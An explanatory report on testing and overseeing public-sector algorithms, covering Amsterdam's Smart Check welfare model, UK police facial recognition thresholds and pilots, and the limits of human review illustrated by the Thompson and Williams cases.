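Suppose a city wants to know whether a gap as large as the one in Amsterdam's original model, 13.7% against 17.7%, is real or due to chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (the power). The number of people needed in each group is then:

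n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. With shares of 0.137 and 0.177, the test needs about 1,300 people per group, or 2,600 in total. Smaller gaps require much larger samples because the gap is squared in the last term. Detecting a difference between 0.137 and 0.157 would take about 4,900 people per group.

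Amsterdam's pilot had nearly 1,600 applications. Even if half had come from each group, it would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting the four-point gap. With 400 people in one group and 1,200 in the other, the chance would have been below 50%. A pilot of this size can easily miss a serious bias, so a finding of "no significant difference" would have been weak evidence that there was no bias.

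A pilot can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a relative difference of 22%, and the pilot had included 800 of each. A gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women alike. Checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. With eight separate comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is about one in three. Some of the reversal in Amsterdam may therefore have been noise. De Koning was suitably cautious, concluding only that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

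The same pilot was large enough to test the city's other goal, which was to reduce investigations. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants, they would flag about 112 out of 1,600, and that number would rarely vary by more than 20 in either direction by chance. A model that flagged 150 would clearly be creating more work. Smart Check's failure to reduce investigations is therefore stronger evidence against it than the reversed bias is.

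Wrong flags are rarer at the fictional benefits office, so its pilot has to be bigger. If the model wrongly flags 6% of one group and 7.75% of another, about the same relative gap as in Amsterdam, the office needs about 3,300 people in each group to detect the difference. With two equally large groups and 10,000 applications a year, it would have to run every application through the model for eight months. An office that can't wait that long should say before the pilot begins that the pilot can detect only a larger gap.

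### Success of a safeguard or failure of a project

On a favourable reading, staged deployment worked as intended, because Amsterdam found a bad result after three months and stopped. The Dutch national government had earlier used an algorithm to profile families receiving childcare benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. By comparison, Amsterdam made few mistakes and disclosed enough for outsiders to study them.

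Critics see the experiment as an expensive way to reach an answer the city already had. The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, called for an end to it in March 2022, before the first test results. The council argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and other inputs in response, but continued the experiment. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. The city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte, and one elected councillor wondered how many people it could have hired to talk to residents instead.

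Some people who worked on AI fairness regret the end of Smart Check for a different reason. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Until the city acts on that bias, it is holding its caseworkers to a lower standard than it applied to Smart Check.

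The safeguard worked better in the final decision than in the steps before it. The trial run found a real problem, but the city assumed its correction had worked and used the model on real applicants without first testing it on new cases. The results alone did not determine the final decision either. Groot Wassink said later that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Without public scrutiny, the same results might have led to the 12 extra months.

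De Zwart's main objection is that judging people by data on how others behaved is illegitimate, however accurate the model is. No pilot can settle this, because a pilot measures how well a system does a job, and voters or their representatives have to decide whether anyone should do that job at all. Amsterdam's councillors had little opportunity to do so, because officials told them about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

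### Croydon's fixed cameras

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reached the opposite decision after a pilot of live facial recognition in Croydon, south London. The technology compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The force usually runs it from a van, but between October 2025 and March 2026 it used cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street, and switched them on only when officers were nearby.

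The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the force counted one false alert. Recorded crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and recorded violence against women and girls was 21% lower.

The arrests are good evidence that the system can find wanted people. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so ordinary policing had probably stopped looking for her. But the total doesn't show how many of the 173 people the police would have found anyway, or how many arrests the same officers would have made on other duties. The force compared the fixed cameras with its vans, and Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* repeats the force's claim that the average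 time to locate a wanted person fell by more than half. That comparison helps in deciding how to mount the cameras, but not whether to have them.

The crime figure is much weaker evidence. A before-and-after comparison can show that recorded crime fell, and using the same months of the year removes the effect of seasons, but it can't show why crime fell. Halfway through the pilot, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* nevertheless said that the pilot had "helped drive down crime" in one ward by 12%.

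Crime was falling elsewhere too. Offences recorded across London dropped by 3% in the year to March 2026, according to the Greater London Authority. *Crime falling in Enfield despite continued rise of hate offences* (Ives, 2026) reports that offences in Enfield, a borough across the city that had no part in the fixed-camera pilot, fell by 12.6% in the first three months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Croydon did about 7.5 percentage points better than London as a whole, but slightly worse than Enfield. Neither is a proper control, since the periods differ and Enfield is a whole borough rather than a high street, but the police could have chosen several similar town centres for comparison before the pilot began.

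Other policing changed at the same time. The Mayor of London's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London* (2026) links a 14% drop in theft, robbery and vehicle crime to investment in local policing and a crackdown on hotspots. The police chose Croydon partly because it was a hotspot. If a force picks the worst of 20 town centres this year, that town will probably look better next year whatever the force does, because its ranking was partly bad luck.

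Police also used facial recognition the year before. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports 249 arrests from all such operations in Croydon since the start of 2024, only 103 of them from the pilot's first three months. So the 10.5% figure compares fixed cameras with a period when police were already using facial recognition vans. If facial recognition does cut crime, this comparison could understate its effect.

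One arrest every 35 minutes also implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months. They could still have affected crime at other times, by taking repeat offenders off the streets or by making people think the cameras were on. But with so few hours of use, a large effect is harder to believe without a comparison group. The announcement also doesn't give the number of offences behind the percentage. A fall from 400 offences to 358 could easily be chance, while a fall from 4,000 to 3,580 almost certainly wouldn't be.

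The 21% fall in violence against women and girls is more suggestive, because sexual offences and stalking rose across London over the year. It would be stronger evidence if the police had named this measure in advance. They presented it as the largest reduction, and the largest of several changes is usually partly due to luck.

In January the Metropolitan Police promised an evaluation and said it had no plans to expand the fixed cameras. By June it had announced that the cameras would go up in the West End and Soho by December and across more of London from 2027, citing Croydon's arrests and fall in crime (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). The force had won a court case in April over whether its policy was lawful, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the cameras reduce crime. In November the policing minister was still only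 promising legislation to set "parameters and principles" for the technology (Inside Croydon, *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

Earlier police trials had the same weakness. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports Yeung and Li's finding that tests of live facial recognition in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020 produced no clear evidence of benefit. The Metropolitan Police could run a better trial during the expansion at little cost, because it plans to move the new cameras as crime patterns shift. It could list 20 suitable places, choose ten at random to get cameras in the first six months, and publish the crime counts for all 20.

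## Choosing how sure a system must be before it raises an alert

The cameras in Croydon alerted officers only when a passer-by's face scored at least 0.64 against a face on the police watchlist, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's record of its live facial recognition. A force can change this threshold without buying new software, and doing so affects both how many innocent people the system flags and how many wanted people it misses.

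### From a face to a score

POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, describes how face matching works. The software finds a face in an image, turns its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with stored ones. Each comparison gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. The software disregards stored templates that score below a threshold and reports the rest as possible matches.

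Each face recognition product calculates scores in its own way, so a threshold of 0.64 in one may be stricter than 0.80 in another. A score of 0.64 also doesn't mean a 64% chance that two pictures show the same person. Bad light or an odd angle can lower the score of a correct match, and two strangers who look alike can score highly. Raising the threshold removes some wrong matches but also loses some correct ones.

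British police scan crowds live, as in Croydon, and also run retrospective searches. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes how an investigator starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and software looks for that person in a stored database. Police run over 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs.

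A false match in live scanning affects someone walking past the camera, whereas one in a database search affects someone police photographed after an earlier arrest, who may have been nowhere near the crime. A search of 19 million pictures is also far more likely to turn up a lookalike than a check against a watchlist of 18,000, so it needs a stricter threshold to keep false matches equally rare.

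The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured the trade-off for the database's software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory (NPL) reused photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets from a 2022 test of other software, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures. Some searches were for people with a picture in the database and others were for people without one.

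| Threshold | People missed, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | False matches, per 1,000 searches for someone not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 misses 16 more people and avoids 25 false matches. Raising it again to 0.90 misses another 55 people and avoids only 2 more false matches. Whether either change is worthwhile depends partly on how often the wanted person is in the database. If nine in ten searches are for people who aren't in it, the figures for false matches matter nine times as much as the figures for misses.

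The real database probably produces more false matches than the table suggests, because it is about 105 times as large as the test database. If every 180,000 pictures added an independent 0.2% chance of a false match, a search of all 19 million at a threshold of 0.85 would have about a 19% chance of at least one. That figure is probably too high, since the chances aren't independent. Even so, a threshold that looks safe in a small test can be too low for a national database.

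### The same threshold in two crowds

The number of wanted people in a crowd matters as much as the threshold. The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces in the year to September 2025, and POST reports that 2,067 of the resulting 2,077 alerts were correct. The British Transport Police began a pilot at London railway stations in February 2026, using software from the same supplier, NEC, and a threshold of 0.64. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology, gave the pilot's early results in June, and the table uses the figures from its *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

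| | Metropolitan Police | British Transport Police |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | Over 330,000 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 1 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | About 3 |
| False discovery rate | 0.5% | 100% |

The two systems had about the same rate of false alerts per face. For every million faces, the Metropolitan Police had about 657 correct alerts and three false ones. At that rate, the transport police would have had about 217 correct alerts. They had none, so their single false alert meant that 100% of their alerts were wrong.

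The watchlists probably explain much of the difference. The Metropolitan Police usually had between 17,000 and 18,700 people on theirs in 2026. The British Transport Police limited their pilot to people of interest to their force and used only their own custody pictures. The cameras may also have missed some wanted people, who would not appear in the alert record. The force could check for misses by putting volunteers on the watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting the alerts.

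A single false alert is also weak evidence of the false-alert rate. The pilot could still plausibly have produced one false alert if the true rate were three times as high or a fifth as high. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives a later total of more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, at a cost of £320,000. An inspector should check these second-hand counts against the force's own deployment history.

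The Metropolitan Police's record gives better evidence that false alerts per face stay fairly steady. From January to mid-October 2026, it lists about 4.6 million faces and 17 confirmed false alerts, or 3.7 per million. Correct alerts varied much more from place to place. Cameras in Brixton raised 25 alerts from about 39,700 faces on 14 May, while cameras in Leicester Square raised one from about 28,200 on 6 August. If every operation had Leicester Square's rate of correct alerts that day, about 9% of alerts would be wrong.

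The public can easily misread such figures if a police force doesn't make clear what it is counting. The transport police told passengers that about 1 in 230,000 "recognitions" in the Metropolitan Police's live use was incorrect. That figure only makes sense as a rate per face scanned. Most people would take a "recognition" to mean an alert, and about 1 in 208 alerts was wrong.

Low totals can also hide unequal errors. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, and the system treated everyone alike, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 years of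 similar results. If a quarter were, it would do so about once in 2,400 years.

### The database threshold that police raised and then lowered

The Home Office upgraded the Police National Database's face search in 2021. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that the department's 2022 tests found seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false positives for women than for men. In winter 2023 the government commissioned NPL's independent test, which found large differences between groups.

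| Group | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.85 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database had about a 10% chance of returning someone else. The test included only 60 Black women, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white people. At 0.85, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed Black people more often than white or Asian people, which may spare guilty suspects and harm their victims.

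NPL also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who gets wrongly matched more than the software's bias does. It recalculated the results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false matches, so the software's bias still mattered.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" gave "results of limited benefit", and police leaders reversed the change the following month.

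The public found out more than a year later. The Home Office published the test in December 2025, and the journalists revealed the reversal soon afterwards from the council's documents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had heard of the bias only the week before. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

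The elected commissioners who oversee police forces were harsher. In APCC (2025), their association's leads on technology and race wrote that police had used the software without adequate safeguards. They knew of no case in which it had harmed anyone, but put that down to luck rather than design.

The Home Office and the police council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But *Summary* (2025), the government's account of the test, reports that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In NPL's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate. If the 99% figure comes from those results, police had gone back to a range in which the test found clear differences between groups.

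### What the forces lost

The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. A possible match can be the wrong person, and the published figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct, so they don't show how much the fall hurt investigations.

NPL's results suggest that very few of the lost matches were correct. When the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.90, the share of correct matches that the software found fell only from 99.8% to 91.9%. If the real searches behaved like the test and both settings were in that range, correct matches would account for only about one of the 42 percentage points that the forces lost. Nearly all the rest would have been false leads, which take up detectives' time and put innocent people under suspicion.

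The forces can reasonably answer that NPL used clear photographs, while detectives often have a blurred frame from a shop's camera. A correct match from a poor picture gets a lower score, so a higher threshold could lose many more correct matches than it did in the test. NPL notes that the threshold may need adjusting for picture quality.

The police could have settled the question from their own files by listing, for a sample of past searches, each possible match, its score and whether the investigation later confirmed it. That would have shown how many confirmed suspects each threshold would have missed. Counting possible matches alone makes a looser threshold look better, because a looser threshold adds matches whether or not they are correct.

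### The case for the technology and the case against it

Police argue that face matching finds dangerous people whom they would otherwise miss or find too late. The government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* describes a man who admitted 79 burglaries after a database search identified him. In another case, several men forced their way into a vulnerable woman's home and one assaulted her. A search produced an identification within ten minutes, and police arrested a man within a day.

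The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in a year from live scanning, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Police have charged or cautioned more than 1,000 people since they began using the technology. These are serious benefits, and about two-thirds of the public supports police use of it. But these figures don't show that police would have missed the same people with a somewhat higher threshold.

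Many critics object to more than the error rate. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC that live scanning "treats millions of innocent people like suspects". Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, made a similar point with the 2024 figures, which Computer Weekly reports as 804 arrests from nearly two million faces. Police therefore made one arrest for about every 2,500 faces scanned, or 0.04%, though this isn't an error rate, since most people in any crowd are not wanted.

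Privacy International (2026), another campaign group, wants the government to ask first whether police should use such systems at all, or could use something less intrusive. Changing the threshold wouldn't resolve this, because the cameras scan everyone at any setting. The police reply that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't trigger an alert.

Critics object to the database's threshold itself. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told the journalists that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police council replied that the higher threshold had seriously reduced operational effectiveness. The Home Office added that trained officers check every result before anyone acts on it. These checks may catch many false matches, but they don't remove the unequal risk of appearing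 on the list.

### A new algorithm and a promised law

The Home Office has bought replacement software for the database and had it independently tested. It expected the software to be in operation in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says that forces can roll it out from 2027. The announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias". The department had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation". If the variation depends on the setting, a force could bring it back by choosing a different one.

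Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the old software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that police had kept custody pictures they should have deleted, which adds to the number of faces a search can wrongly match.

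Britain still has no law specifically on facial recognition. The government "intends to introduce" one, along with an independent watchdog, according to its response to the consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology if it broke the rules. Police technologies would also need independent tests for bias. A test before launch won't prevent a repeat of 2024 unless the watchdog is also told about later changes to the threshold.

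### Who should be able to change a threshold

The people who made the decision in 2024 represented the police forces that wanted more leads. Nobody who might be wrongly matched had a say, and the regulator didn't know there was a decision to make. Even a regulator that knows about such a decision may not examine the setting. ICO (2025) audited two Welsh forces' facial recognition but looked at governance and the use of personal information rather than assessing the technology in detail.

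Suppose the head of fraud control at the fictional benefits office wants to lower the model's threshold so that it flags 1,500 applications instead of 1,000, and 60 of the extra 500 warrant investigation. The overall false discovery rate would rise from 60% to 69%, but 88% of the additional flags would be wrong. At five hours per investigation, the office would spend about 42 hours on each extra case it found, compared with 12.5 hours per case now. Whoever approves the change needs to see the figures for the additional flags as well as the new average.

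Two-person approval suits this decision. The head of fraud control can propose a lower threshold, but an official who has no savings or arrest targets to meet should decide, after telling the regulator and giving it time to object. Staff who discover a serious bias should be able to raise the threshold or pause the system immediately, because waiting for a committee would expose more people to that bias. The official should review the change within a few weeks, since missed cases also do harm.

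The record of each change should give:

- the old and new thresholds, the date, and who proposed and approved the change
- how many correct and wrong flags the office expects at each setting, for each group it compares
- the evidence behind those estimates, drawn from real cases of the kind the system handles
- what happened afterwards, and when the office will review the decision

The office should publish the thresholds too, as the Metropolitan Police and the British Transport Police do. A suspect gains little from knowing that the threshold is 0.64, because he can't see his own score. Publication lets outsiders notice a change, provided the records are consistent. POST gives the Metropolitan Police's threshold for 2024–25 as 0.6, while the force's 2026 record shows 0.64 throughout. The difference could be a real change or rounding.

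Someone also has to check the arithmetic. The Metropolitan Police's entry for Uxbridge on 1 October 2026 lists one false alert among 12,308 faces and gives the rate as 0.00008%. The correct figure is about 0.008%. The entry for Catford on 10 September lists 13 alerts in total, but its 13 true alerts and one false alert add up to 14. Neither error changes the overall picture, but anyone who relied on the printed rate for Uxbridge would think false alerts were a hundred times rarer than they were.

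## Requiring a person to check the output

The Home Office is one of many public bodies that trust trained staff to catch their software's mistakes. Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for a person to oversee a public algorithm, and concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this trust is mostly misplaced.

The reviewer's first job is to catch errors before they hurt anyone. A reviewer can also use discretion, for example by noticing that an applicant reported the wrong income because she was in hospital when her payslip came. Finally, a named official takes responsibility for the decision, so the applicant has someone to question. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts with little human checking, is the usual example of what can go wrong without a reviewer. But an official can sign a decision,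 and so become responsible for it on paper, without doing the work of checking it for errors.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an investigator at the fictional benefits office checks each of the year's 1,000 flags before the office opens an investigation. Ten minutes is enough to read the reasons for the flag and skim the claim. At that length, the checks take about 167 hours a year, or about 17 hours for each of the ten investigators. In an hour, the investigator can also compare the claim with other records and phone the applicant, but the checks then take 1,000 hours a year, or two and a half working weeks per investigator.

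An investigation takes five hours, so the one-hour check saves as much time as it takes if it prevents 200 of the 600 needless investigations. The ten-minute check has to prevent only 34. A manager who looks only at hours will prefer the short check, but mistakenly clearing a correct flag also saves five hours. The office therefore needs to know which flags the investigators clear, as well as how many.

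Giving reviewers more time helps little unless they also have information independent of what the model used. For example, a model might flag a claim because a payroll record shows a second job, when the record actually belongs to someone else with the same name. An investigator who only rereads that record will reach the same wrong conclusion, but a call to the employer would reveal the mistake.

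Reviewers also need training in how the system fails and how often. The EU AI Act requires public bodies to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. People may act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the system raised no alert. Training can reduce this tendency, but Green cites studies in which it persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

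Letting staff disagree with the system has little effect if disagreeing is risky for them. If an investigator clears a flagged claim that later proves fraudulent, the log shows that she cleared it, but if she accepts a wrong flag, the investigation closes without a finding and nobody asks why it began. Some agencies make this worse by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval only when staff override the system. The benefits office should ask for a short reason for either decision, and should treat an honest mistake the same way whether the investigator accepted the flag or cleared it.

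### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 a live facial recognition camera near London Bridge raised an alert for Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. The software had matched him with his brother, for whom a court had issued an arrest warrant. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) write in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

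Big Brother Watch, whose director brought the case with Thompson, says the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers checked Thompson for scars and tattoos even though he had shown them several identity documents. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the stop at 30 minutes. Computer Weekly quotes Thompson as saying his bank cards and passport "weren't enough" to convince the police. According to the judgment, officers let him go after looking at police records on his brother. A picture of his passport on his phone confirmed who he was.

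Comparing the two faces was a poor check in this case, because a person can confuse brothers who look alike as easily as the software did. The passport was much better evidence, since it gave a name and date of birth. Experience may also have made officers slow to dismiss an alert, since only 2.1% of the force's alerts between January and early September 2024 were false.

But the officers already had doubts and kept looking for proof that he was someone else, so simple deference to the software doesn't explain what happened. A force therefore has to tell its officers what evidence is enough to end a stop, as well as to think for themselves.

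The Metropolitan Police adopted a policy in September 2024 that instructs officers to assess each alert and not to treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention. It also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025 the system raised 12 false alerts, and in four of those cases officers had no contact with the person. The officers' assessment therefore stopped at most a third of the false alerts from leading to an encounter, and possibly fewer, since officers may have lost sight of someone in the crowd.

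Thompson lost the case on 21 April 2026. The judges held that the revised policy sufficiently limits where police may use the cameras and is therefore lawful under human rights law. They did not decide whether the officers had treated him properly, because he had withdrawn his claim about the stop under an agreement that included a payment from the police. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) stresses that the ruling covers only the revised policy. Thompson said he planned to appeal.

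### Robert Williams and the need for other evidence

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a shop theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him with a picture of the thief, and police then relied on a photo lineup shown to a witness. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit alleged that the detective left out facts the magistrate needed to decide whether to issue a warrant. The city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and agreed to change its rules.

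A lineup looks like a second opinion, but it can repeat the first mistake. EFF explains that face recognition finds people who resemble the suspect. If police put such a person straight into a lineup, a witness may well choose him because of that resemblance. The rules attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) therefore require evidence of other kinds:

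- Police may search only for suspects in serious violent crimes or first-degree home invasions, so the theft in Williams's case would no longer qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before a detective receives it as a lead.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is reliable evidence against the suspect besides the match. The officer who shows the pictures must not know which one is the suspect.
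- A match and a lineup identification together are not enough for an arrest. The detective needs further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data, and written approval from two commanders.
- The report on the match must describe anything that makes the picture unreliable, such as poor light, and must accompany any request for a warrant.

An earlier, weaker version of these rules provides the clearest evidence of what they achieve. Detroit police told Michigan Public for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that after Williams's arrest they had introduced a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Yet the ACLU refers to several more recent false arrests in the city involving facial recognition. Newsday reports that the police chief announced further rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking.

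Extra reviewers help less than they seem to when they all look at the same two pictures. If three people each accept a wrong match half the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it one time in eight. If the same resemblance fools all of them, they will accept it nearly half the time. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness. It generally requires two people to separately verify a match from a remote identification system before anyone acts on it, but both can make the same mistake. The law can also exempt police from this requirement. The 2024 Detroit rules are stronger because they call for other evidence, such as phone data or DNA, which usually won't be wrong for the same reason as a face match.

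The settlement also requires records that an inspector can use to check whether the new rules work. Police had to audit their cases from February 2017 to August 2023 for arrests that lacked independent evidence, and tell prosecutors about any they found. An inspector can compare the share of such arrests in that period with the share since 2024. The inspector can also count how often commanders refuse an arrest, because the approval forms have a box for "denied". A drop in wrongful arrests would be weaker evidence on its own, because few cases are known and police may now search in fewer kinds of case. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

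### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green sorts the 41 policies by what they require people to do. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as the EU's data protection law does. Green considers these policies the weakest, because an agency can satisfy the wording by having someone approve every output without reading it. Most of the disputed public systems, such as those in courts and child protection, already leave the final decision to a person.

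Another 14 policies stress officials' freedom to depart from the software's advice. Green argues that people use this freedom badly. Independent researchers who watched London police use live facial recognition found that officers judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk scores that favour release, and several studies found that they were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

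The remaining seven policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that reviewers can disagree, understand the system and weigh all the evidence. Green finds little experimental support for this approach. Explanations of a system's output, for instance, can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies buying software because it predicts better than their staff do, then asking the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

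If people can't check the output effectively, Green argues, requiring them to do so is harmful because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who use it. After Williams's arrest, the companies behind the software blamed the officers. Detroit's police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and called the investigation horrible. The investigation was poor, but his department had chosen the software and, at the time of the arrest, had no specific policy for using it.

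### Excessive trust and selective trust

Automation bias is a form of excessive trust. People also trust software selectively, following advice that fits what they already believe and rejecting the rest. A prejudiced reviewer may therefore disagree with the software quite often and still make its errors worse.

The largest experiment here comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they returned. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how well someone would do. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.

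The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair AI and 477 to receive advice from the generic one. They told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

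The warning made little difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women over men. Those who used the fair AI favoured neither, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and against Italians.

Yet the professionals did not defer much to either system. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The study thus found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system even when it does better, but biased advice still changed who got chosen. Reviewers can be sceptical of a system in general and still fail to correct its bias.

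This study's evidence for selective trust is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues write that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. Personal preferences did affect the choices, but the effect was about the same size with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the advice neither removed people's prejudices nor strengthened them. Adding sums is also very different from judging a benefit claim, and the participants mostly had no other source of information about the applicants.

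Research on officials has produced mixed results. A 2023 study cited by Gaudeul and colleagues found that street-level officials, who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. The most encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff see a score for each family when they decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined cases in which the tool produced erroneous scores, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of them. Because the study covered real decisions about families, it deserves more weight than a laboratory task, though it covers only one agency.

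Kaya and Bogers (2026) write that few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring, despite much research on the fairness of the algorithms themselves. An agency that promises effective human review usually can't cite a study of a system like its own.

### Replies to Green and his alternative

The Allegheny result suggests when review can work. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and a judge cannot look up the answer. Whether a payroll record belongs to the right person is a fact that a reviewer can check. People should do better at this if they have time and can see records the model did not use. Green's argument is therefore stronger against review of risk scores than against review of matches and records, although Thompson's case shows that officers can mishandle even a simple fact.

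Review can be worthwhile even when it is far from perfect. Suppose the benefits office's investigators clear 300 of the 600 wrong flags and, by mistake, 40 of the 400 correct ones. The share of flags that are wrong then falls from 60% to about 45%, and 300 people avoid a needless investigation. Deciding whether that is worth losing 40 correct flags is the same kind of choice as setting a threshold.

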